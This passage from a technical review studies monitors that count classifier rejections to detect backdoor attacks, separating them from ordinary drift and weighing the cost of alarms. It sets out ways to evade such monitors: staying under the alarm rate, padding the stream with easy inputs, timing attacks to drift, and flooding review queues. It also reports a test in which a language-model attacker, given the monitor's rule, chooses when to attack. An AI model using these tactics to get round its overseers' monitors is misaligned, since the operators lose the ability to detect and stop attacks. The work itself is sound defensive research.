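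This holds for every possible sequence of events, so an attacker who knows the rule and watches M can't get around it. Before an alarm, M is below 1/α, so each of the H terms in the average is below H/α. If the observed rate were far above p₀, the term whose candidate rate is closest to it would exceed H/α. The permitted gap between the observed rate and p₀ shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, so if H becomes four times as large, the permitted number of excess events only about doubles.

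A monitor set for a single rate has no such limit. An attacker can stay just below the rate at which the monitor's statistic starts to climb, and the expected excess then grows in proportion to H. Singh calculated the best possible attack over 100 trials with p₀ = 22.5%, α = 5% and an attacker who could raise the event rate to 88%. The expected excess was 35.22 events against a monitor set for the 88% rate and 13.73 against the mixture, which had a false-alarm probability of 3.3% at the normal rate.

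Singh then tested the monitors on the simulated banking assistant, with a language model deciding when to attack. The test used 48 matched sets of runs, each with the same 24 tasks. The attacker received the monitor's exact rule and the current value of its statistic. Both monitors used p₀ = 5% and α = 5%, and the single-rate monitor was set for a violation rate of 50%.

| | Violations per run | Runs stopped | Tasks carried out per run |
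|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 12.00 | 0 of 48 | 24.00 |
| Single-rate monitor | 4.71 | 38 of 48 | 16.69 |
| Mixture monitor | 3.81 | 45 of 48 | 12.21 |

The mixture monitor reduced violations by 68%, but part of that reduction came from cutting the number of tasks carried out by almost half. At the unmonitored rate of one violation per two tasks, the 12.21 tasks carried out under the monitor would have produced about 6.1 violations. The rest of the reduction came from the attacker attacking less often, on 68% of tasks under the mixture monitor compared with 99% without a monitor. The proven limit on the excess is about 12.4 events for these settings, which is more than the attacker achieved even without a monitor, so the experiment supports the monitor's practical value more than it tests the theorem.

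Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 control runs without an attack. This is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because the control runs contained no violations. M falls after every task without a violation, so an alarm was impossible.

The monitors help less in very short deployments. When Singh replayed the two monitors on four-task recordings, each reduced the average number of violations only from 2.00 to 1.56.

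### Counting rejections instead of violations

Singh's monitor counted violations that a trusted program had verified from the final state of each task. If an operator counts rejections instead, the false-alarm guarantee still holds as long as p₀ is at least the true rejection rate on clean inputs. A clean stream contains many counted events, unlike Singh's control runs, so false alarms can happen.

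The theorem limits the damage from an attacker who wants violations, because each violation adds to the count. Against an ordinary backdoor, it limits only how often the attack fails, because the attacker wants the classifier to accept triggered inputs and each acceptance reduces the monitor's evidence of an attack.

For 100,000 inputs with p₀ = r0 = 5% and α = 1%, the limit is about 1,020 excess rejections. Each triggered input adds s − r0 to the expected excess, which gives the following limits on the expected number of triggered inputs before the monitor stops the classifier.

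| Triggered inputs rejected (s) | Triggered inputs, at most | Accepted, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,200 | 120 |
| 20% | 6,800 | 5,500 |
| 10% | 20,400 | 18,400 |
| 5% or less | no limit | no limit |

The protection therefore depends on the rejection rule as much as on the monitor. If an attacker finds a trigger that lowers s from 90% to 20%, the permitted number of accepted triggered inputs rises about 45-fold, and the theorem provides no way to detect this increase.

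An attacker can also get around the limit by padding the stream with easy inputs. Sending 20,000 of them lowers K − p₀t by 1,000, and Singh's statistic carries that reduction forward, so it offsets the increase from a later attack. The CUSUM's reset prevents an attacker from building up such a reduction in advance, although easy inputs sent during the attack still slow the CUSUM's rise. An operator could run both monitors and divide the permitted false alarms between them.

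The original guarantee still holds for one kind of backdoor, the kind meant to cause rejections, as in the attack by Lorenz and colleagues on certified classifiers. Each excess rejection is itself the harm, so Singh's formula directly limits the damage, regardless of the trigger share or when the attacker sends the inputs.

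## Telling an attack from an ordinary change in the inputs

An alarm is evidence that the rejection rate has changed from its baseline. An attack can cause this, but so can *drift*, a change in the incoming data that no attacker caused. If drift raised the rate, the monitor has correctly detected a change, but the alarm is still a false alarm because no triggered inputs are arriving. Collecting more data doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the monitor more sensitive to small drifts as well as small attacks.

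Suppose drift changes the rejection rate on clean inputs from r0 to r0′. The overall rate then becomes

r1 = (1 − π)r0′ + πs

In the running example, the rejection rate rises from 5% to 5.85% because 1% of inputs carry the trigger and the rule rejects 90% of those. The rate would also be 5.85% if there were no attack and r0′ were 5.85%. The monitor measures only r1, and r0′, π and s are unknown.

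### Four ordinary changes that look like an attack

Each of these changes raises the rejection rate by the same 0.85 points as the attack.

| Change | How the rate reaches 5.85% |
|---|---|
| New camera | A new camera model takes 10% of the pictures, and the rule rejects 13.5% of them |
| Holiday | The share of pictures taken at night rises from 23% to about 30%, while the rule still rejects 2% by day and 15% at night |
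| New class | A new kind of road sign makes up 1% of inputs, and the rule rejects 90% of them |
| New customer | One customer adds 10,000 inputs a day to the usual 100,000, and the rule rejects about 14% of them |

The holiday is the easiest case because the daytime and night-time rates stay the same, so an operator who keeps a separate baseline for each would get no alarm. A new camera does change a rate, but the operator can photograph the same signs with the old and new cameras and compare the rejections.

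A new customer has no history to compare with. Recording a baseline from the customer's first week is risky, because an attacker could open an account and send triggered inputs from the first day.

The new road sign is the hardest case to tell from an attack. Like triggered inputs, pictures of it were absent before, make up 1% of the stream and share a visual pattern, and the classifier may assign them all to one class. The clearest difference is that a person would find no existing class that fits the new sign, but would still label a stop sign with a sticker on it as a stop sign.

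An attacker can also wait to attack until a holiday or a camera replacement, so that the operator has an innocent explanation for the rise in rejections. The operator should check that this explanation accounts for the whole rise. If a new camera takes 10% of the pictures and the rule rejects 8% of those, the camera accounts for only 0.3 points of the 0.85-point rise.

### Evidence that rejections follow drift

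Researchers have long used measures close to the rejection rate to detect drift. An early example is MD3, a monitor that tracks the share of inputs about which a classifier is uncertain (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017, *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*). One version uses 20 decision trees and counts an input as uncertain if the more likely of two classes has a probability of at most 75%. If a rule rejected exactly those inputs, the share MD3 tracks would be the rejection rate.

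MD3 raises an alarm when a running average of this share moves more than two standard deviations above or below its value in training. It then requests correct labels for the next batch of inputs. If accuracy has fallen by more than two standard deviations, it retrains the classifier. Otherwise, it dismisses the alarm.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested MD3 on six datasets in which they scrambled some features halfway through the stream. MD3 detected the change every time they scrambled the most informative quarter of the features, which reduced accuracy considerably. It raised no alarms when they scrambled the least informative quarter, which made little difference to accuracy. A monitor that compared histograms of all the features raised 12 alarms in those six harmless tests.

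In one artificial example, the inputs moved to regions where the classifier was confident and wrong. The error rate rose by 50 percentage points, while the share of uncertain inputs changed by at most five points. Sethi and Kantardzic considered such extreme changes rare in practice, but attackers design ordinary backdoors to have a similar effect.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) point out in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* that an attacker can probe a classifier with test inputs, then design attacks that a general drift monitor such as MD3 misses. Their replacement, Predict-Detect, is a group of classifiers designed in advance to make such attacks easier to detect. On simulated attacks, it gave reliable warnings and needed labels for less than 6% of the data on average. They also argue that a defender should accept slightly easier evasion if it prevents attackers from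 imitating legitimate inputs perfectly, because perfect imitations can't be detected. The simulated attackers altered inputs to get past an honestly trained classifier, so the results don't show how well the method detects backdoors.

Malware detection provides longer records of real drift. In *Transcending TRANSCEND* (2020), Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues trained a classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following four years. Their system, Transcendent, compares each app with known apps of the predicted class and rejects it if it is more unusual than a set share of them. They set the cut-offs to reject less than 15% of apps, or about 20 a day. Rejections began near that rate, rose each year and averaged 26.45 a day.

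A monitor with a baseline of 20 rejections a day would have counted about 790 in an average month instead of 600, a difference of roughly eight standard deviations, and would have raised an alarm without any backdoor. The rejections were still useful, because in two of the three versions of Transcendent, all the rejected malware would have evaded the classifier. When Barbero and colleagues instead set cut-offs on the classifier's output probabilities, the share of apps rejected in each class was unrelated to the loss of performance.

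Drift and attack are harder to distinguish in malware detection, because malware authors change their apps partly to avoid being detected. For an operator looking for a backdoor, these changes still count as drift.

In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2026) measured how far the number of rejections departs from a target. Their evaluation framework, AURORA, sets a cut-off each month using unlabelled scores from earlier months, then counts how many new apps the classifier rejects. The table shows the results on Android apps from 2014 to 2018 with a target of 50 rejections a month.

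| Classifier and score | Average rejections per month | Months in which rejecting apps improved performance |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, distance from the class boundary | 36 | 89% |
| CADE, probability of the predicted class | 564 | 1% |
| CADE, distance from known classes | 10 | 4% |

The same apps caused an elevenfold excess of rejections under one score and a large shortfall under another. Some of the difference may come from monthly retraining, since each method chose which apps people would label for it. Even so, a change in the rejection rate clearly depends on the score as well as the drift. Drift can also produce confident errors, so a confident wrong answer does not prove there is a backdoor. When CADE used the probability of the predicted class, about 40% of its answers were wrong even among the fifth of apps it was most confident about.

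### Tests that ignore harmless change

Some monitors raise an alarm only if the classifier's errors have increased. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test the hypothesis

average error since release ≤ error before release + tolerance

Before release, the monitor uses labelled data to calculate an upper confidence limit on the classifier's error. As labels for new inputs arrive, possibly after a delay, it updates a lower confidence limit on the average error since release. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a set tolerance. The lower limit is valid at all times simultaneously, so the operator can choose the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm, even if the inputs keep drifting.

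One experiment used altered pictures of handwritten digits and a tolerance of 10%. Shifting the digits within the picture was the only change that consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm, even though it looks like the mildest change to a person. The monitor correctly ignored other alterations that were easy to see.

This test detects even confident errors caused by a backdoor, because it compares the classifier's answers with the correct labels. However, the attack can stay within the test's tolerance if few inputs carry the trigger. If 1% of inputs carry it, the overall error rate rises by at most one percentage point, so a test with a tolerance of five points classifies the attack as harmless. The operator could instead track errors among the inputs assigned to one class. If the target class normally receives 10% of inputs and the classifier accepts every triggered input, triggered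 inputs make up about 9% of that class during the attack.

Averaging can also delay the detection of a dormant backdoor. Suppose an attack begins after 100 clean days and raises the error rate by ten points. With a tolerance of five points, the average error since release does not exceed the limit for another 100 days. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to avoid this delay by starting a new test at every input and guaranteeing only the average time between false alarms.

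Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted the method for operators who get no labels after release. They train a second model on labelled data to predict how large the first model's error will be on each input, and flag inputs whose predicted error is high. The test relies on a simple division:

share of inputs with a high error = share flagged with a high error + share not flagged with a high error

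The test omits the last term because it can't be measured without labels. The result is still a valid lower limit on the share of inputs with high errors, but the omitted term can include the errors a backdoor causes. The second model learned where the first one goes wrong on ordinary data, so it may predict a low error for a triggered stop sign. If its training data include triggered signs with the attacker's labels, it will learn that the first model classifies them correctly.

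The false-alarm guarantee also requires that flagged inputs with low errors become no more common than they were before release. A new camera could violate this condition if its pictures look difficult but the classifier still labels them correctly.

Over thousands of artificial changes to four datasets, the test detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data from different states and years, it detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues note that other signals related to error, such as how close a prediction is to 50%, can replace the second model. Counting those uncertain predictions would be very similar to counting rejections, and a backdoor that produces confident predictions would evade it in the same way.

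Labelling a small sample avoids the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few correct labels in each round with many labels supplied by a model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error = A + B − C

A is the error on the unlabelled inputs according to the model's labels. B is the true error on the correctly labelled inputs, and C is the error on those inputs according to the model's labels. Suppose A is 12%, B is 6% and C is 11%. The model's labels overstated the error on the correctly labelled inputs by five points, so the estimate is 12% minus five points, or 7%. The estimate is correct on average however poor the model's labels are, so the false-alarm guarantee holds without any assumption about their quality.

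The choice of labelling model affects how easily monitoring can reveal a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues allow the monitored classifier to supply the labels. Its labels would then match all its answers, A and C would both be zero, and only the correctly labelled sample could reveal the attack. If 1% of inputs contain the trigger, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. A separate model that classifies stickered stop signs correctly would also reveal the errors in the much larger unlabelled set. The labelled inputs must also be a random sample of the stream. If staff label only the rejected inputs, the correction will not account for any triggered inputs that the classifier accepts.

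*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turns Rejectron, the method from PQ learning, into a practical test. Like Rejectron, the test trains new classifiers to agree with the original one on its training data but disagree with it on the new inputs. It then repeats the procedure with fresh clean inputs in place of the new ones. If disagreeing is much easier on the new inputs than on the clean ones, the original classifier's answers on the new inputs are unreliable.

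The test also prioritizes agreement on the training data by giving each disagreement on a new input a weight of only 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new inputs. It therefore shares Rejectron's weakness when an attacker has poisoned the training data. The new classifiers will tend to agree with the original on triggered inputs, so the test will tend to treat those inputs as safe. Training the new classifiers on clean data from another source would avoid this.

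The test can work with as few as ten new inputs if most of them have changed. But if only 1% of the inputs in a stream contain the trigger, a random sample of ten has a 90% chance of including none of them.

### Two warnings about changing systems

The guarantees of sequential alarms depend on assumptions that real data can violate. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested one such alarm on a system that adjusts forecasts as new measurements arrive. The alarm used a betting e-process to test whether the forecast errors were exchangeable. Its threshold was meant to limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%. They ran three versions of the system on five real data streams, with three forecasting models and three random seeds, for 135 runs in total.

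The monitor raised at least one alarm in each of the 135 runs, although no more than about seven runs would be expected to have one if the errors were exchangeable. Han and Qu had added no faults to these streams, but they don't claim that the streams were free of drift. They therefore ran two controls. On artificial scores that were exchangeable, the monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs, so the program was working. On artificial data without drift that passed through the whole forecasting system, it raised alarms in all 60 runs, so something in the system's own adjustments had made the errors non-exchangeable.

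Changing the alarm did not help. When Han and Qu replayed the recorded values through CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts monitors with thresholds as high as 100,000, both raised alarms in every run. They advise users of such alarms to report how often they go off on clean data and to test the complete program on data known to meet its assumptions.

An operator who counts rejections can run a similar check on a long clean log, with r0 set to the log's own rejection rate. The operator runs the monitor on the log in its original order and on many randomly shuffled copies. If alarms are frequent in the original order but rare after shuffling, the cause is drift or related inputs, and raising the threshold slightly is unlikely to be enough.

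The second warning is that a monitor can miss changes. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier that keeps learning from correct labels after release, with a separate CUSUM tracking its errors. When the data changed, the error rate jumped, but the classifier often adapted before the CUSUM had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

With a medium threshold, the CUSUM missed every small change but only about 8% of changes that raised the error rate by 33 percentage points. It missed 96% of changes that raised it by 50 points, because the classifier adapted to the largest changes fastest. With a higher threshold, it detected almost no changes. With a lower one, it detected most changes but raised too many false alarms when the classifier already made some errors before the change.

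The CUSUM in this study needed correct labels, but a similar problem can affect a count of rejections if the operator keeps adjusting the cut-off. For example, a system might reset its cut-off every 5,000 inputs so that it would have rejected 5% of the latest batch. If an attacker then puts the trigger in 1% of inputs, the rejection rate first rises to 5.85%. The CUSUM calibrated to one false alarm per million inputs needs about 7,700 inputs to detect that rise. After 5,000, however, the new cut-off brings the rate back to about 5%, so evidence stops accumulating even though the attack continues.

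The operator can avoid this by keeping a fixed copy of the classifier and rejection rule and counting the inputs that copy would have rejected. The live system can then adapt without affecting the monitor. The fixed copy will become outdated, so the operator eventually has to replace it and measure r0 again on clean inputs.

### Finding the cause after an alarm

To investigate an alarm, the operator needs the inputs as well as the log of decisions, so the system should store recent inputs for at least as long as detection is expected to take. The table shows what the extra rejections would typically look like under each explanation, based on how each change works rather than on experimental results.

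| Explanation | Correct labels | Predicted classes | Source | Independently trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New camera | Existing classes | Many | The new cameras | Also less confident |
| Holiday | Existing classes | Usual mix for the conditions | Many | Also less confident |
| New class | No existing class fits | Often one or two | Many | Also wrong or unsure |
| New customer | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer | One account | Often less confident |
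| Backdoor | Clear, but different from the prediction | Often one | One or many | Usually correct |

The most direct check is to label a random sample of rejected inputs and another of accepted ones. In the running example, triggered inputs make up about 15% of rejections, so a sample of 50 rejected inputs would contain about seven or eight of them. About one in 940 accepted inputs contains the trigger. If the rule instead accepted every triggered input, the operator would have to label about 280 accepted inputs for a 95% chance of finding one. When the rejection rate falls, the operator therefore needs a much larger sample of accepted inputs.

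The people who label the sample should not see the classifier's predictions, which could influence them. If they label a picture "stop" and the classifier predicted "speed limit", the disagreement is informative even if they don't notice the trigger.

Overall accuracy is a weak test of whether an alarm was real. With 500 labels and a normal accuracy of 90%, measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.3 points from chance alone. An attack with the trigger in 1% of inputs lowers accuracy by at most one point, so an operator following a procedure like MD3's would usually dismiss the alarm. The operator should look at the kinds of errors as well as their number.

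Several errors with the same predicted class suggest a backdoor with a single target. Suppose the classifier predicted "speed limit" for eight inputs in the sample that clearly show other signs. Ordinary blur would probably have produced a wider range of mistakes. However, a new sign that resembles a speed-limit sign could also concentrate errors in one class, and a backdoor that shifts each class to the next would spread them across several.

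If the suspicious inputs share a visible pattern, the operator can test whether it causes the errors. If it does, covering the pattern should restore the correct prediction, and pasting it onto clean pictures should produce the suspected target class. For example, if a backdoor works 90% of the time and the yellow square is pasted onto 20 clean signs of other classes, the classifier should label about 18 of them "speed limit". A harmless mark would leave most predictions unchanged.

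This is strong evidence that the pattern controls the classifier, but it does not prove that anyone planted it, since "natural" trojans behave similarly. The test is much harder if the trigger differs for each input, and it can fail if the backdoor works only on certain classes.

Grouping the extra rejections by account, camera, place and time may reveal a common source. That source could be an attacker, but it could also be a new camera or customer, so the operator should compare when the rejections began with maintenance records and new contracts. If the operator suspects a camera, they can move it to another road. If the extra rejections continue at the old location, something in the scene, such as a sign, is more likely to be the cause. An attacker can avoid a common source by using many accounts.

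A second, independently trained model can help distinguish an attack from drift without human labels. Drift such as fog should make both models less confident, while a backdoor should affect only the model that contains it. Suppose the second model uses the same kind of rejection rule and normally accepts 30% of the inputs that the first one rejects. If the first model rejects 5,000 of 100,000 inputs a day, the second accepts about 1,500 of those. If an attack then causes 850 extra rejections and the second model accepts all the triggered inputs, that number rises to about 2,350. With 850 extra rejections from drift, it rises only to about 1,750 if the second model still accepts 30% of them.

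The same comparison can find triggered inputs that the first model accepts with confidence. The operator can search the entire stored stream for inputs that the two models confidently assign to different classes, which are good candidates for human labelling. These inputs are not a random sample, so the operator still needs one to estimate the error rate.

Two models from different suppliers may still share a backdoor if both suppliers started from the same downloaded model or trained on the same poisoned dataset. Even a clean second model may have low confidence on a stop sign with a large sticker, because such stickers are unusual. It would then reject many of the triggered inputs too, and the attack would look more like drift.

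## The costs of false alarms, missed attacks and responses

Investigating an alarm takes staff time even if the cause turns out to be a new camera, and pausing the classifier during the investigation can be far more expensive. A higher alarm threshold reduces both staff time and downtime, but more triggered inputs get through before the alarm. To choose a threshold, the operator has to express staff time, downtime and the harm from those inputs in the same unit, such as money.

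### A cost for each threshold

The expected cost per year has three parts:

cost = (false alarms × cost of each) + (triggered inputs accepted before an alarm × cost of each) + (rejections × cost of handling each)

The number of triggered inputs accepted in one attack is, on average, the detection delay times π(1 − s).

In the running example, the classifier receives 100,000 inputs a day, with r0 = 5%, s = 90% and π = 1%. Suppose there is one attack a year on average and each accepted triggered input costs $10,000. The table compares two thresholds for the CUSUM tuned for π = 1%, using two services as examples. One service can pause for $200, perhaps by asking customers to wait. The other is a fleet of driverless taxis, and each pause costs $50,000.

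| | Threshold 6.5 | Threshold 9.1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year | 36.5 | 2.8 |
| Triggered inputs accepted per attack | 7.7 | 11.2 |
| Yearly cost if a false alarm costs $200 | $84,300 | $112,600 |
| Yearly cost if a false alarm costs $50,000 | $1,902,000 | $252,000 |

The first service should use the lower threshold and the second the higher one. The two thresholds cost the same when a false alarm costs about $1,040. The table omits the cost of handling about 1.8 million rejections a year, which is nearly the same at both thresholds.

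In general, the CUSUM's detection delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the average time between false alarms (*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, 2026). Here, doubling that time adds about 960 inputs to the delay, or roughly one more accepted triggered input per attack. Increasing it by 1% saves 1% of the yearly cost of false alarms but adds about 14 inputs to the delay, which costs $138. The total cost is therefore lowest at the threshold where false alarms cost about $13,800 a year, whatever the cost of each one. That allows 69 false alarms a year for the first service and one every 3.6 years for the second.

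The number of attacks per year is a guess. If attacks come once in ten years rather than once a year, the best budget for false alarms is a tenth as large. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls such a threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", so the operator should revise it when the stakes change.

Factories use longer formulas that also include the cost of finding and repairing a fault. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) extends a popular formula that Lorenzen and Vance published in 1986. But *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) disputes that formula for charts that carry evidence forward, such as the CUSUM. An operator who needs the extra detail can simulate the monitor instead.

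The simple formula assumes that the attack continues until the alarm. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) used a CUSUM to recognise unknown ships from their radio signals in trials of limited length. At a low threshold, 13.8% of trials with known ships raised a false alarm, and the median delay for unknown ships was 5.8 transmissions. At a high threshold, false alarms fell to 1.0%, but 37% of trials with unknown ships ended after 50 transmissions without an alarm. An attacker who sends only a few triggered inputs may likewise finish before the monitor reaches any sensible threshold.

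### How the two cut-offs interact

A stricter rejection rule may catch more triggered inputs, but it also rejects more clean ones, which gives reviewers more work and makes the count vary more by chance. The table uses invented but plausible values of s, with π = 1% and a fixed window that has 90% power and a false-alarm probability of 0.001.

| r0 | s | Clean inputs rejected per day | Window needed | Triggered inputs accepted in that window |
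|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 1,000 | 4,700 | 14 |
| 5% | 90% | 5,000 | 13,100 | 13 |
| 10% | 95% | 10,000 | 24,300 | 12 |

The strictest rule accepts a much smaller share of triggered inputs, but the monitor takes five times as long to detect the attack, so the number accepted hardly changes. At $1 per review, moving from the first rule to the third costs about $3.3 million a year and saves about $20,000 per attack. The stricter rule is more valuable against an attack too light for the monitor to detect, because it keeps stopping 95% of triggered inputs rather than 70%.

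A stricter rule may not raise s. If the classifier gives nearly every triggered input a confidence of 0.99, raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.9 adds only rejections of clean inputs. The operator then pays for more reviews and gets a noisier rejection count.

Reviews can also pay for themselves by correcting ordinary errors. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, calculate the highest price worth paying per review:

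break-even review cost = errors' cost saved per input / share of inputs reviewed

One study tested reject options on 15 datasets, including fraud and medical data, and set the cost of a missed rare case at ten times that of a false positive. When a review cost half as much as a false positive, the study's method had an average cost 38.6% lower than the best cut-off without reviews. The method reduced costs only when reviewers made errors in fewer than 18% of cases. An operator can apply the same formula to the extra reviews that a stricter rule causes, counting both ordinary errors and triggered inputs.

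### Rare triggers and the value of a count

Suppose one input in 10,000 is triggered, and a rule rejects 95% of triggered inputs and 1% of clean ones. On a day with 100,000 inputs, it rejects about 9.5 triggered inputs and 1,000 clean ones. So only 0.94% of the inputs it rejects are triggered, even though the rule is accurate on both triggered and clean inputs.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about break-ins on a small computer network. The network produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 and wrongly flagged about one ordinary record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be right. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be right, and Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention to the alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate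 Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem persisted more than 20 years later.

The number of rejections can still reveal an attack even if most rejections are wrong. The attack adds about 9.4 rejections a day, but the daily count has a standard deviation of about 31, so one day's count reveals almost nothing. Over 214 days, the attack adds about 2,000 rejections, while the standard deviation of the total is only about 460. That is enough for 90% power at a false-alarm probability of 0.001. However, this test takes 21.4 million inputs, and even a small drift in that time could hide the attack or be mistaken for it.

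Counting rejections separately for each source makes the evidence more useful. If all ten daily triggered inputs come from one of 100 cameras, each with 1,000 inputs a day, that camera's rejection rate rises from 1% to 1.94%. Monitoring that camera's count can reveal the attack in about five days, even after allowing for 100 separate tests.

The rarity of attacks affects alarms as well as rejections. With one attack a year and the CUSUM thresholds from the first example, about one alarm in 37 is real at a threshold of 6.5 and one in four at 9.1. At 13.8, about 98% of alarms are real if chance is the only source of false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes a detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times. A monitor with several thresholds also lets the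 operator wait for stronger evidence before taking a costly step.

### When rejections overload the fallback

Each rejected input goes to a *fallback*, such as a person or a simpler model. Lorenz and colleagues use two formulas for its effect, where a is the overall rejection rate:

- total utility = (1 − a) × model utility + a × fallback utility
- total cost = model cost + a × fallback cost

Utility here means how well a component does its task. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time and a simple fallback, which handles the inputs the model rejects, is right 70% of the time. At a rejection rate of 5%, overall accuracy is 93.75%. If an attacker raises that rate to 50%, accuracy drops to 82.5%. The formula treats the model's utility as fixed, so it leaves out the wrong answers that an ordinary backdoor causes on accepted inputs.

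The cost formula includes a model run for every input because the model runs before the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model to classify an input. With a person as the fallback, the average cost per input is then 51 model runs at a rejection rate of 5% and 501 at 50%.

Those averages assume that there are always enough reviewers. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal give the condition for a stable queue:

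(inputs per day × rejection rate) / (reviewers × reviews each can do per day) < 1

Suppose 11 reviewers can together handle 5,500 inputs a day, or 500 each. The usual 5,000 rejections take up 91% of that capacity. In the running example, the attack adds 850 rejections a day, so the backlog grows by about 350 a day. Tired reviewers may also make more mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of sending inputs to them.

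Even without a backdoor, an attacker can overload the system that reviews the inputs a classifier rejects. *Escalate or Close* (2026) studied fast models that check web requests and pass doubtful ones to a slower system. If the slower system can handle ten requests a second, about 200 ordinary requests a second will overload it. With a model called Clef doing the first check, 122 harmless requests a second were enough if they resembled attacks. With a simpler text model, 30 were enough. Adding about 3,000 meaningless characters to each request lowered Clef's limit to about ten a second, but the simpler model passed on at most 5% of these padded requests, so the two models had different weaknesses. Refusing all long requests would have blocked 7% of the distinct requests recorded from normal traffic.

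One solution is to reject fewer inputs when the queue is long. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best rule for a language model backed by human experts. The system sends a question to the experts if

cost of an error × probability of an error > cost of review + expected cost of the delay it adds

If an error costs $20 and a review costs $2, a system with no queue should send for review any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If each review also causes delays that cost $4, the threshold rises to 30%. *Queue & AI* (2026) likewise finds that the threshold for review should rise with congestion and fall as undetected errors become more costly.

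Relaxing the rejection rule when a backlog builds up is reasonable for ordinary errors but risky during an attack. An attacker could flood the queue until the rule relaxes, then send triggered inputs. The relaxed rule would also bring the rejection rate back towards normal, so the monitor should count the inputs that a fixed copy of the rule would reject, as with any cut-off that adapts. The operator should also limit how far a backlog can relax the rule for high-risk inputs.

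### Matching the response to the evidence

If p is the probability that an attack is under way, a response is worthwhile when

p × harm it would prevent > cost of the response

Responses with minor drawbacks therefore need only weak evidence. *REACT* (2024), a system for responding to intrusions in vehicles, similarly compares each response's drawbacks and benefits and checks whether the conditions for using it are met.

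| Response | Main cost | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | Storage and computing | An alarm at a low threshold |
| More human review | Reviewers' time | A stronger alarm, or a suspicious source or class |
| Another model | More ordinary errors | A strong alarm that drift does not explain |
| Repair while running | Wrong labels for some clean inputs | Confirmed triggered inputs and a way to select similar ones |
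| Withdrawal | Loss of the service | A pattern shown to control the classifier, unless pausing is cheap |

Closer logging can include a test that takes more compute, such as running a second model on every input. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, developed a CUSUM that switches between tests that differ in quality and in the resources they need. It limits how often each test runs before a change, yet its detection delay stays within a constant of the delay from always using the best test. An operator could likewise run the second model only when the rejection count looks suspicious.

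Sending more inputs to human reviewers works best when the operator has narrowed down which inputs the attack affects. If the suspected target class receives 10% of inputs, reviewing everything assigned to that class stops every triggered input among them. This also adds about 9,500 reviews a day to the usual 5,000, so the operator may have to start with inputs from one camera or account.

Switching to another model affects every input. In the running example, 100 triggered inputs are accepted each day. If the other model is unaffected by the trigger but is five percentage points less accurate, it makes 5,000 more ordinary errors a day. Even if an attack is certain, the switch is worthwhile only if accepting a triggered input is at least 50 times as harmful as an ordinary error. If there is a one-in-four chance that the alarm is real, accepting a triggered input must be at least 200 times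 as harmful.

### Repairing a model while it runs

A self-driving car cannot simply ignore a sign with a suspicious sticker. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, therefore developed a method, FIRE, that tries to recover the correct label without changing the model's parameters. It assumes that a trigger shifts the values inside the network in roughly the same direction for every image, and works as follows:

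1. Average the internal values for about 100 clean images at several depths in the network.
2. When another detector flags an image, update the average for all flagged images so far. Do the same for blurred and recoloured copies, in which the trigger should have less effect.
3. Estimate the trigger's shift from the differences between the flagged average and the other two averages.
4. Subtract that shift from the image's internal values, starting at the shallowest depth, and finish the classification. Output the first label that differs from the original prediction, or keep the original if none does.

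Ahlers and colleagues tested FIRE on 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network. For seven attacks on one CIFAR-10 network, average accuracy on triggered images rose from 21.8% on the first image in the stream to 72.8% on the tenth. Across all 21 combinations, accuracy on the tenth image ranged from 42% to 89% and was always higher than with ZIP, a method that cleans images with a generative model. In three of the traffic-sign tests, however, accuracy was lower on the tenth image than on the first. FIRE took about 11 to 27 milliseconds per image, while ZIP took at least 1.4 seconds.

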